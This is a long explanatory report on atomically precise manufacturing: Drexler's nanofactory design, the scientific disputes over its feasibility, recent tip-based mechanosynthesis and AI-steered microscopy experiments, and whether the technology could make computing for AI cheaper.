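# Atomically Precise Manufacturing, Advanced AI and Military Competition: The Risks Argued Over and the Governance Proposed

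## What is atomically precise manufacturing, and why did it become a policy question?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for making large products with nanoscale machines that guide molecules into exact positions. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. The machines would use simple chemicals, power and a data file to build an object with almost every atom where its designer chose. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and older texts call it "molecular manufacturing" or "molecular assembly". Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

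Atomically precise manufacturing became a policy question because a working system could make weapons and more of its own manufacturing machinery, as well as solar cells and medical devices. Whoever had one such factory could soon have a great many, with little need for suppliers or a large workforce.

### From gas to a finished object

The mature form of APM is a nanofactory. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), published by the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes it as a programmable machine, desktop-sized or larger, that turns data files into objects, much as a 3D printer does. Its raw materials would be molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

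Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) works through the case of a product weighing one kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres across. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) retraces the design stage by stage.

The process starts in a liquid full of small organic molecules. For diamond-like products, the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group, would start from natural gas, propane or acetylene. The edge of the machinery has receptors, which are pockets shaped to bind one kind of molecule and keep others out. A molecule drifts into its pocket and binds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* covers an early design in which the receptor then rotates from the outside of the enclosure to the inside, where the mechanism forces it to release the molecule. Inside, machinery holds each molecule in a known orientation and carries it to where it is needed.

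The next step is mechanosynthesis, forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive molecules to chosen positions. Mills do most of this. They are fixed mechanisms that each repeat one operation at high speed on a stream of passing workpieces. A mill presses a reactive fragment against a particular spot on the workpiece, and the fragment bonds there. The machine controls where the two molecules meet, and ordinary chemistry does the rest. Drexler has spent years correcting the idea that tiny fingers would pick up single atoms and set them down.

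Heat makes this hard because everything at this scale vibrates, and a part that moves too far will react in the wrong place. The designs therefore favour stubby, stiff components. In a popular account of 1991, Drexler put the achievable error rate at one in a trillion. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at that rate an object of that mass built one atom per step would contain about fifty trillion errors, which its design would have to tolerate.

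The mills make blocks up to about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. Computer-controlled arms then join the blocks into larger blocks, those into components, and the components into the product. The whole system has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the last. Drexler calls this convergent assembly and gives the example of a car. Robots build the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each of those from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down to molecules, which takes only ten levels.

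In theory, the cycle takes only about an hour because small machines have short strokes. If their tips move at the same speed, an arm 100 nanometres long completes ten million strokes in the time a metre-long arm completes one. In the Open Philanthropy interview, Drexler assumed parts spaced one nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres per second, which gives 100 million reactions per second for a single device. He then cut the figure to one million to allow for everything else a factory has to do.

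*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) starts from the point that a single device, however fast, is no use on its own. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 trillion years to place a kilogram of carbon, so finishing within an hour would take something like 10¹⁶ devices working in parallel. Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micrometre, so the arms alone would fill less than a teacup, though power, cooling and transport would need room too. All these numbers are calculated, and nobody has measured them on a working factory.

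### What living cells already do

Every living cell does a related kind of assembly with ribosomes, molecular machines about 20 to 30 nanometres across that build atomically precise proteins. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA, holds the next amino acid against the end of a growing chain until the two bond, and moves to the next instruction. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, argues that the ribosome performs each of the basic operations his factories need, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, also take it as proof of principle.

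The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build to a programme, but a nanofactory would have to do much more than a ribosome does. A ribosome makes one kind of bond. It works in water, relies on random thermal motion to deliver its building blocks, and produces a flexible chain that must then fold up by itself. In bacteria it adds roughly twenty amino acids a second, while one of Drexler's proposed devices would perform a million operations a second. No organism makes diamond, let alone diamond gears. The dispute over feasibility is about whether stiff machines could build to a programme without water, very fast and in many materials.

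### How it differs from other nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" has caused a lot of confusion because people associate it with things Drexler did not mean. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* observes that materials scientists who hear it think of carbon nanotubes and chip factories, while some science fiction readers think of a swarm of robots that consumes everything.

The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. This includes sunscreen ingredients, coatings for stain-resistant trousers, and impressive laboratory work such as folding DNA into designed shapes. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review of the subject, excludes all of this from APM because none of it allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see and handle.

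The idea of a swarm has a source in Drexler's own first book, which imagined microscopic "assemblers", some able to copy themselves, cooperating like microbes to build large things. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, later analysis by him and others found this an inefficient way to manufacture. The swarm gave way to a factory in a box about the size of a microwave oven. No single device in the factory can copy itself. Each does one job, and only the whole set working together can make the parts for another factory. Similarly, a welding robot in a car plant can't build another welding robot, although an industrial economy can. By Drexler's account, runaway replicators ("grey goo") would have to be designed deliberately. A nanofactory could build only what its chemistry and programming language allowed.

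### Three grades of the technology

A weaker version of APM might work even if Drexler's full design fails, so it helps to know how much of the design must work for the consequences to follow. Ben Snodin, who studied the question at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposed three grades in 2022. Core APM is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. The ribosome is such a system, so core APM already exists. Complex APM adds most of Drexler's engineering, with intricate, very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum, performs many operations per second and feeds progressively larger assembly systems. Snodin requires this grade to be only "mostly" atomically precise. Consequential APM is complex APM that also meets economic criteria. It must make a wide range of complex, very high-performance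 products for at most $1,000 per kilogram, and a machine must produce its own weight in product within three days.

Those thresholds are far looser than Drexler's figures, and Snodin calls this grade a watered-down version of what Drexler describes. Drexler's desktop design makes its own weight in an hour, about seventy times as fast as the threshold. A price of $1,000 per kilogram would be far too high for steel beams but very good for electronics, since a smartphone sells for several times that by weight.

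The three-day figure matters most when a production system is making more production equipment. It is then a doubling time, the time the system needs to make the equivalent of itself. A one-kilogram machine that doubles every three days grows into about a tonne of machines in a month. At Drexler's speed, the same growth takes ten hours, as long as there is enough power, cooling and raw material.

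### Why the products would be cheap, and what people hope for

The main reason to expect low prices is also that nanofactories could build more nanofactories. The price of a computer chip today has to cover a plant that cost billions of dollars and equipment that only a few firms can make. If nanofactories made their own equipment, its cost would fall towards that of its inputs, mostly common elements and energy. The energy cost would not be negligible, as Drexler guessed in the 2015 interview that energy use would be five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, on the same scale as smelting metal from ore. Land, design work and human labour would still cost something. Snodin raises the more basic doubt that complex APM could work and still be too unreliable, or too expensive to maintain, to make products cheap.

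One hoped-for benefit is stronger materials. Small flaws weaken strong solids such as diamond, and a process that left almost none could make components far stronger than steel for their weight. Drexler expects spacecraft built this way to cost at most a tenth as much as today's. He also envisions medical devices small enough to work inside a cell, where they could detect its condition and respond to it. In 2013 he pictured rolls of solar film tough enough to surface roads and roofs, and enough cheap power to remove excess carbon dioxide from the air within decades.

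Umbrello and Baum, who assessed the effects on society, also ranked environmental gains at or near the top. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air already exist, but building and running enough of them costs too much, and cheap solar power would reduce the larger part of that cost. They expected only modest gains from general material wealth, because an extra dollar does less for people who are already well off and because the owners of the technology might keep most of the proceeds. Their ratings are unquantified judgements. The military effects are harder to dismiss. In its review, Open Philanthropy judged that APM would probably make new weapons much easier to develop, and quick and cheap to produce from a very small industrial base.

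### How the debate has moved since 1981

Drexler's *Molecular Engineering* (1981) argued that once scientists could design proteins, they could build molecular machinery from them that would position reactive groups with atomic precision. *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the idea and its dangers to the general public, and *Nanosystems* (1992) made a narrower and more careful technical case.

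The dangers gained wide attention in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a warning in *Wired* as the US government was preparing a large nanotechnology programme. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley called assemblers physically impossible and, in a published exchange in 2003, accused Drexler of scaring children. That year Congress considered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, a US journal of technology and society, reported in 2004 that the final law instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved, and that an industry group had lobbied to remove the original study.

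Drexler's supporters say that materials scientists hijacked the word "nanotechnology". Jones (2011), a physicist and critic of Drexler, argues in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that this is too simple, because surface science, colloid chemistry and precision engineering were thriving fields long before they took the label and the funding that came with it. Nevertheless, a later article in The New Atlantis found that no federal nanotechnology funding had gone to Drexler's version.

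Drexler restated the case in *Radical Abundance* (2013). A very small literature on risk followed, including Open Philanthropy's review, work by Umbrello and Baum, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Much of this work came from the effective altruism movement. Snodin guessed in 2022 that the movement had had at most the equivalent of half a person working on the subject over the previous five years.

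Since 2025, the subject has returned in writing on advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, including the development of new weapons of mass destruction. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, describes three stages of runaway growth in physical production: AI-directed human workers, then fully automated robot factories, then nanotechnology. Drexler has also returned to the subject in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, which says AI has removed the obstacle that held up the 1981 plan for forty years, the difficulty of designing proteins. The post also warns that a long chain of developments remains, and it ranks the whole prospect below AI itself in importance.

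## Can it be built, and how close are today's laboratories?

No known law of physics rules out atomically precise manufacturing, and laboratories can now perform its central chemical step a few atoms at a time, in a vacuum and extreme cold. Nobody has yet made a working machine part this way. Experiments have mostly settled whether a tool can make a chosen molecule form a chosen bond, which chemists still disputed in 2003. They have barely addressed the larger question of whether such operations could become fast, reliable and varied enough to run a factory.

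### The case in *Nanosystems*

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler designed machine parts that nobody could make in 1992 and used standard physics and chemistry to calculate how they would behave. Where he was unsure of a number, he tried to pick a pessimistic one, so that the design could still work if the true value was somewhat worse than he expected.

Much of the work concerns how stiff a tool tip must be to stay on target despite its thermal vibration. If the tip is treated as a weight on a spring of stiffness s, its typical displacement is σ = √(kT/s), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, within the range Drexler uses, gives a displacement of about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. To stray that far, the tip would need about 27 times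 the thermal energy kT, and the chance of that is around e⁻²⁷, or one or two in a trillion. This is close to the error rate Drexler quoted in 1991.

The result is very sensitive to stiffness. With a spring half as stiff, the same slip happens about once in a million operations, which is why the designs rely so heavily on diamond and similar materials.

Friction also matters more as machines shrink, because smaller parts have more surface relative to their volume. Drexler designed bearings whose atomic bumps do not line up, so that the forces between the two surfaces nearly cancel. The remaining drag comes mainly from vibrations passing through the material. By his calculation, the power lost to this drag rises with the square of the speed, so slow machines waste little energy. Physicists have since measured a similar effect in graphite. Flakes rotated out of alignment with the layer below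 slide with almost no friction, but they can rotate back into alignment and lock.

The calculations are strongest for single parts. Drexler and others modelled bearings, gears and a pump atom by atom, but nobody has simulated a whole factory. Detailed quantum simulations of moving parts are hard to run for more than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while one operation at Drexler's pace of a million per second lasts a million picoseconds. Wear and rare side reactions happen on the longer timescale, so *Nanosystems* has to rely on approximations for them. Even if every calculation in the book were correct, that would not prove that ten stages of machinery could run together for an hour.

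### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated the matter with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection is that a machine directing a chemical reaction would have to hold every atom involved, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit. Besides the two atoms that bond, a reaction involves others nearby, so that roughly five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom held firmly enough to carry would bond to the finger and could not be released.

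Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers for gripping individual atoms. A tool would hold one reactive fragment by an ordinary bond and bring it to the target, and bonding forces would determine where the neighbouring atoms settled. Enzymes and ribosomes already direct reactions without gripping each atom.

Smalley then turned to the comparison with enzymes. He said that enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot produce a silicon crystal, steel or titanium. He knew of no chemistry without water in which pressing two molecules together would be enough to steer a reaction. Drexler answered that stiff machinery in a vacuum would steer reactions by keeping reactive groups away from everything except their intended partners.

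Smalley's argument about fingers failed because it was aimed at a design that Drexler had not proposed. His question about chemistry without water was a good one, but in 2003 very few experiments had addressed it. A group in Japan published one that year, using a microscope tip to press a chosen silicon atom out of a cold surface and to put a single atom into a gap left this way.

### Heat, friction and the route from soft to hard

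In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), and in a list of six challenges published online the following year, Richard Jones argued that Drexler's engineering works against the conditions at the nanoscale, though he has never claimed that physics forbids nanofactories. At that scale everything shakes, surfaces stick together, and water feels as thick as treacle. Living cells use these conditions. A protein chain finds its shape because random shaking lets it try many, and the motors inside cells harness random jolts. Drexler's machines would have to resist the same shaking with stiffness alone, which Jones thought was unlikely to work.

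He raises several specific challenges. A very small diamond gear has most of its atoms at or near the surface, and those atoms may rearrange themselves so that the part no longer has its designed shape. Sliding parts might lose much more energy to vibrations than Drexler calculated, and the resulting heat would make the shaking worse. The factory's clean interior also has to take in raw material from outside, and a single stray reactive molecule that came in with it could jam a mechanism.

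Supporters answer that hydrogen atoms can cap the loose bonds on a diamond surface, that successive stages of receptors would filter the feedstock, and that a factory could run more slowly if friction were a problem. The pace Snodin requires for consequential APM is about a seventieth of Drexler's. If the power lost to friction rises with the square of speed, running at that pace would waste about a seventieth as much energy per operation. Jones's objection is therefore much more serious for Drexler's figures than for slower versions that would still be consequential.

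Drexler's 1981 route begins with proteins, which are soft and work in water, and ends with diamond machinery in a vacuum. Soft machines would have to build stiffer ones along the way, and Jones also found no concrete account of how. Supporters have been slow to provide one. Freitas and Merkle chose to skip proteins and build diamond directly with a microscope, but even for that route, the Nanofactory Collaboration says the first comprehensive description of a path to a working factory came in 2025, thirty-three years after *Nanosystems*.

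### One surface or every material?

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes. In an exchange of letters with Chris Phoenix in 2004 and 2005, he accepted that mechanical force could drive chemical reactions. But he objected to the inference from a reaction that works on one predictable surface to a machine that builds almost anything. Every surface has its own chemistry, so a method developed for silicon helps little with diamond and even less with a metal, whose surface atoms may move around at room temperature.

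Moriarty's objection rules out a universal factory but not a carbon-only one, and supporters have largely narrowed their plans accordingly. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine tools for building diamond and related structures from carbon and hydrogen, with germanium used in the tools themselves. A factory limited to such a set could still make very strong structural parts and possibly computers, but not most of what a modern economy uses.

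He also tried the chemistry himself. In 2011 his group used the force of a probe tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other. The experiment mechanically controlled a bond's angle, which is still far short of adding a new atom.

### What two national reviews concluded

Two official reviews came out while these arguments were fresh, and people on both sides have cited them for more than they contain.

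The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in 2004. Most of the report covers the uses and hazards of ordinary nanomaterials, with a short annex on self-replicating machines. The academies had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and thought them too remote a prospect for regulators to spend time on. But they were responding to public alarm about tiny robots, and did not examine in detail the case for a factory whose individual parts cannot copy themselves.

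A US National Academies committee examined the question more closely, holding a workshop and discussing *Nanosystems* in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It found that Drexler's kind of calculation used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It called for experiments to test the models. Neither review reworked Drexler's numbers. The committee considered the idea unproven rather than impossible, and little new evidence emerged to change that judgement for nearly twenty years.

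### Turning the microscope round

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now published experiments of roughly the kind the committee wanted. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a fine metal tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls so steeply with distance that it reveals the bumps of individual atoms. The tip is the weak point because its last few atoms determine how it reacts, operators seldom know how those atoms are arranged, and a small collision can rearrange them.

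Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it at 1,200°C for five minutes blunts its point and leaves a clean, flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. The silicon surface opposite holds specially made molecules, each with three legs that bond to the silicon, a rigid cage containing one germanium atom, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine.

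As the pyramid passes over the upright molecules, each one acts as a fine tip and produces an image of the terrace. The terrace is the workpiece, and each molecule also serves as a tool for working on it. To change tools, the operator moves the pyramid over another molecule, which can reach the same spot on the terrace.

In their first experiment, the team coated the terrace with hydrogen and tried to pull off single hydrogen atoms. They raised the voltage until the iodine cap came off, exposing a very reactive carbon end. After lining this up with a chosen hydrogen atom, they set the voltage to zero so that no current could drive the reaction. They moved the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer, withdrew, and took another image. If nothing had changed, they went in again, 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. In the example they describe step by step, the hydrogen came off at a depth of 0.35 nanometres.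 They then used a fresh molecule to inspect the site.

The headline result is that 27 of 28 attempts removed a single hydrogen atom. The other attempt went too deep and stripped a large patch of hydrogen from the probe. According to the supplement, only 20 of the 27 removed the atom the team had aimed at, or about 71% of all attempts. When the team then removed a second atom to complete a pair, all 24 attempts took one atom and 21 produced the intended pattern.

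### Adding carbon and removing silicon

Construction also requires adding atoms, which is harder than removing them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to deposit carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the terrace with voltage pulses, leaving one reactive spot on each side of a groove in the crystal. They then positioned an uncapped molecule under the two spots, set the voltage to zero and pressed. The carbon head bonded to the silicon, and when the surfaces separated, the two carbon atoms stayed on the silicon and settled across the groove.

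The team then placed a second unit beside the first and added two more carbon atoms to each, forming new carbon-carbon bonds and producing two four-atom chains. They also placed nine two-carbon units in the shape of an X. The units survived for days to weeks at 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). The researchers identified the products by comparing their images with simulated ones and ruling out other candidates, so the evidence for the proposed structures comes partly from calculation.

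In June 2026, Blue, Morin and colleagues reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* on work with bare silicon, which has no hydrogen to limit where the carbon can go. The original tool was unpredictable on this surface, leaving its carbon behind in about half of the attempts and often pulling out a silicon atom instead. The team could rarely complete a particular arrangement that needed more than about five steps. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon every time they tried it, including at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence and, in another case, to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

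| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the targeted hydrogen atom | 4 K | 20 of 28 (71%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a two-carbon unit | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second unit beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
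| Leave carbon on bare silicon, in any position | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These yields are good for chemistry on single molecules but far too low for a factory. If the four carbon steps succeed independently, the whole eight-atom pattern comes out right about 70% of the time. The basic placement fails about 7 times in 100, while Drexler's designs call for something like one failure in a trillion, a rate more than ten billion times lower. Even a perfect score of 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

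Inspection and repair could make up part of the difference. A microscope that checks every step can tolerate a far higher error rate than a mill that runs at full speed without checking, although the checking is one reason the microscope is slow.

### What the experiments do to the old objections

The sticky-fingers objection has held up least well. In the carbon experiments, a tool held a fragment, carried it to a site and released it in more than nine out of ten attempts. Whether the tool releases the fragment depends on which bond breaks as the surfaces separate, and a chemist can influence that by changing the tool. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from Biostasis, a cryonics organisation sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that both of Smalley's problems have proved to be design problems in these limited systems. That seems right for silicon and two-carbon fragments.

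Cowie and colleagues' calculations are also awkward for Drexler's side. They put the strengths of the two competing bonds at 5.200 electronvolts for germanium to carbon and 5.139 for silicon to carbon. These figures suggest that the carbon should have stayed on the tool slightly more often than not, but it went to the silicon. The difference is too small for the method to resolve, so the team had to find out by experiment. *Nanosystems* relies on calculations about whole factories, although current methods could not reliably predict the behaviour of one bond.

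The results also give Jones some support. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes moved and paired up in a new place without being directed to. This happened even at 4 kelvin, though the imaging current may have helped in some cases. A designer therefore has to predict how surfaces will rearrange themselves.

The cold matters because thermal energy at 4 kelvin is about a seventy-fifth of its value at room temperature, so the thermal vibration on which so much of *Nanosystems* depends was almost absent. The silicon-removal result is more impressive because thermal energy at 77 kelvin is about a quarter of its room-temperature value, but the team has shown only removal at that temperature. So far, only calculations address whether a tool can place carbon reliably in a warm machine.

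Many pieces are still missing. The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms and lies along the surface, so nobody has yet made a three-dimensional product. The tools handle only hydrogen, silicon and a two-carbon fragment. Each tool molecule works once, and nobody has shown how to reload it. Chemists make these molecules in ordinary glassware, and the process has not produced any part of its own apparatus. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the next stage is fragments that include hydrogen. These have two different ends, so the tool would have to control their orientation as well as their position.

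All of this evidence also comes from one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the data behind the June paper as its intellectual property. The case for APM would be strengthened more if another laboratory repeated the carbon placement than if the Ottawa company built a slightly longer chain.

### How slow is slow?

The CBN papers give success rates but not the time per operation. The best available figure for that time comes from an experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in which an AI system steered the microscope.

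Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, moved carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface with a conventional metal microscope tip. One program located the molecules in each image, another assigned each molecule a target, and a third chose the voltage, current and speed for every push. The third program had learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and received a score for each. It earned 100 points when a molecule ended close enough to its target and at most 10 when the molecule missed, depending on how close it came. Because each real attempt took so long, the team trained the program on stored results from earlier pushes before letting it run the microscope. They also steered the molecules along the rows of the copper crystal, where the molecules slide most easily.

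The system arranged 37 molecules into a pattern that makes electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and measurements confirmed the effect. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which reproduces the US Department of Energy's announcement, first describes more than 25 hours of work without a human operator but later calls the process semi-automated. The research paper also reports that a person reconditioned the tip when it went wrong.

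The job took about 900 attempts, each lasting roughly a minute. Each of Drexler's devices would perform a million operations per second, which is 60 million times as fast. The Oak Ridge system would need nearly two years to do what his device would do in one second. Dividing the whole 25 hours by the 37 molecules gives about 40 minutes per molecule, which would make Drexler's device more than two billion times as fast. CBN's method is probably no quicker, since every operation needs several images and often several approaches.

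Better software can close only a little of this gap. Drexler's speed depends on tiny arms, whereas these microscopes are large instruments that stop to take an image after every move. Reaching that speed would require building such arms, which the technology itself is supposed to make possible. Running many microscopes at once would raise total output without making any of them faster.

The Oak Ridge experiment is also further from manufacturing than CBN's. The molecules slide over the copper and keep their own structure, so the machine forms no new framework of strong bonds. The pattern is flat and uses one kind of molecule. In one test structure, the team accepted placement errors of up to 0.3 nanometres, which was good enough for their purpose. An error that size is about twice the length of a carbon bond and would ruin a diamond gear.

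In May 2026, researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge reported using another method to move tens of thousands of atoms inside a material. This throughput is far higher than anything achieved with single molecules. However, the atoms were already in the solid and stayed there. Rearranging them can change how the material behaves, but it does not build a new object from raw ingredients, and it can position only elements the material already contains.

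### The soft route

Protein designers have the opposite strengths. A bacterium can make vast numbers of identical copies of a designed protein, each a three-dimensional object with every atom in its specified place in the chain. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, are themselves partly protein, so cells build their own equipment. Drexler chose protein design as his starting point in 1981.

General-purpose AI models can now do some of the design work. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound.

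A protein that binds is useful in medicine and as a component of molecular machinery, which needs parts that recognise and hold one another. But it is far from a machine that picks up a molecular fragment and fixes it to a programmed spot. Designed proteins are soft, mostly work in water and are made from a small set of building blocks. Easier design helps researchers try intermediate steps, but it does not provide the step Jones found missing, in which a soft machine builds a stiff one.

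No one has yet combined the two routes. CBN can put a chosen fragment on a chosen atom but makes only a handful of products. Biology makes trillions of products but cannot put a carbon atom on a diamond. A result that combined the routes, such as a protein machine that assembled a rigid structure from a programme, would matter more than further progress on either one. Ventura (2026) still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal in *Engines of Creation at 40*, a friendly survey.

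### The odds, and whether anyone would notice

Few people have estimated the probability that any of this can work. In 2022 Snodin guessed that complex APM, the version with most of Drexler's engineering, had about a 50% chance of being feasible. For consequential APM, which also has to be cheap and fast, he guessed between 5 and 25%. Because consequential APM must meet the requirements for complex APM too, these guesses imply that if complex APM is feasible, there is a 10 to 50% chance that it can also be cheap and fast enough to matter.

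Those are one researcher's judgements, and he made them before CBN published anything. The new results should raise the figure for complex APM somewhat, because they remove one way it could have failed. They should raise the figure for consequential APM less, because the doubts there concern speed, reliability, maintenance and cost, which the experiments either did not address or gave discouraging results on. Forecasts of how soon a feasible system might arrive now depend mostly on what AI does to research.

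People who study the risks have taken some comfort from the claim that dangerous progress would be visible years ahead. Laboratory results so far give good reasons to believe it. Researchers would need many separate advances to get from an 18-atom pattern to a factory, such as reloadable tools, placement at room temperature, a first moving part, and equipment that makes some of its own components. Each would be major scientific news, and most would need expensive apparatus and specialised staff.

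CBN's history is a reason for caution. Its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, was at work by 2008, and Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to a biography of one of its scientists in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The paper on hydrogen removal appeared in December 2025, at least seventeen years after work began. Until then, a careful observer could have followed the patents and noticed who had joined, but would not have known from the scientific literature how well the chemistry was working. CBN had commercial reasons to stay quiet and then chose to publish. A military programme might never publish, and if AI shortened the later steps from decades to months, even an open programme would give much less warning than CBN did.

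## Could it speed up the development of AI?

If atomically precise manufacturing worked, it would probably speed up AI development by making computers cheaper. A nanofactory could build very small, uniform logic parts. Computers made from them would fit more logic into the same space and waste less energy, so each calculation would cost less. Developers could then afford the computing needed for a given level of AI sooner, or progress faster after reaching it.

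The claims about density and energy are based on calculations, since nobody has built the parts. There is much stronger evidence that cheaper computing leads to better AI, because developers have been using extra computing power to improve their systems for more than a decade. But they did this with ordinary chips, so it is unclear how much APM could still add.

### Drexler's mechanical computer

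The computer in *Nanosystems* calculates with moving parts. Rods with knobs, each about a nanometre wide, cross at right angles. The position of one rod stands for a 0 or a 1 and determines whether its knob blocks the other rod. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler calculated that this "rod logic" would execute 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, with each logic gate losing less than 10⁻²¹ joules as heat per operation.

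*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes the benchmark design. A processor with a million gates and 10,000 registers (cells holding one bit each) would fit in a cube 400 nanometres across and perform a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts. That works out to 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which matches Drexler's round number.

By the rounded figure, one instruction uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, enough for 100,000 gate operations at the upper limit of 10⁻²¹ joules each. The processor has a million gates, but Freitas expects each to lose only 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, so together they would use about an eighth of the 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The figures are therefore consistent, but they don't show that a real gate could run on so little energy.

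Freitas expects mechanical computers to be slower than electronic ones of the same size, because atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons. Mechanical computers suit Drexler's purpose because engineers can model them more easily. A nanofactory might well build electronic computers instead, so rod logic is better read as an example of what APM could do than a forecast of what people would build.

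### Logic below Landauer's limit

A gate that loses less than 10⁻²¹ joules seems to violate a physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where kT is the thermal energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Drexler's upper limit for a gate is about a third of that, and Freitas's figure is some 220 times smaller.

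One of Drexler's registers shows where the heat comes from. A ball sits in one of two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier between them so the ball can move freely, and then a spring-loaded rod pushes it to the 0 side. The rod does this wherever the ball started, so the mechanism keeps no trace of the old value, and the work of pushing turns into heat.

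Ordinary logic gates also lose information. A NAND gate takes in two bits and gives out one, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 1, the inputs could have been any of the three other pairs.

Reversible logic avoids this loss by using gates whose outputs always determine their inputs. A Fredkin gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. One bit passes through unchanged and controls whether the other two swap places, so applying the gate twice restores the original bits. A reversible computer calculates an answer, copies it out, and then runs the calculation backwards, recovering most of the energy that moved its parts. It must lose Landauer's minimum energy only for the bits it finally discards. However, it needs memory for intermediate results and time for the backward run, and it saves the most energy when it runs slowly.

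*Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that a conventional design erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate per cycle, and a reversible one fewer than one bit per 10,000 gates. With a million gates, erasing bits in a conventional design would take 5 to 50 times Drexler's entire energy budget. His headline figure therefore depends on reversible logic, but a conventional machine would still execute roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ instructions per joule.

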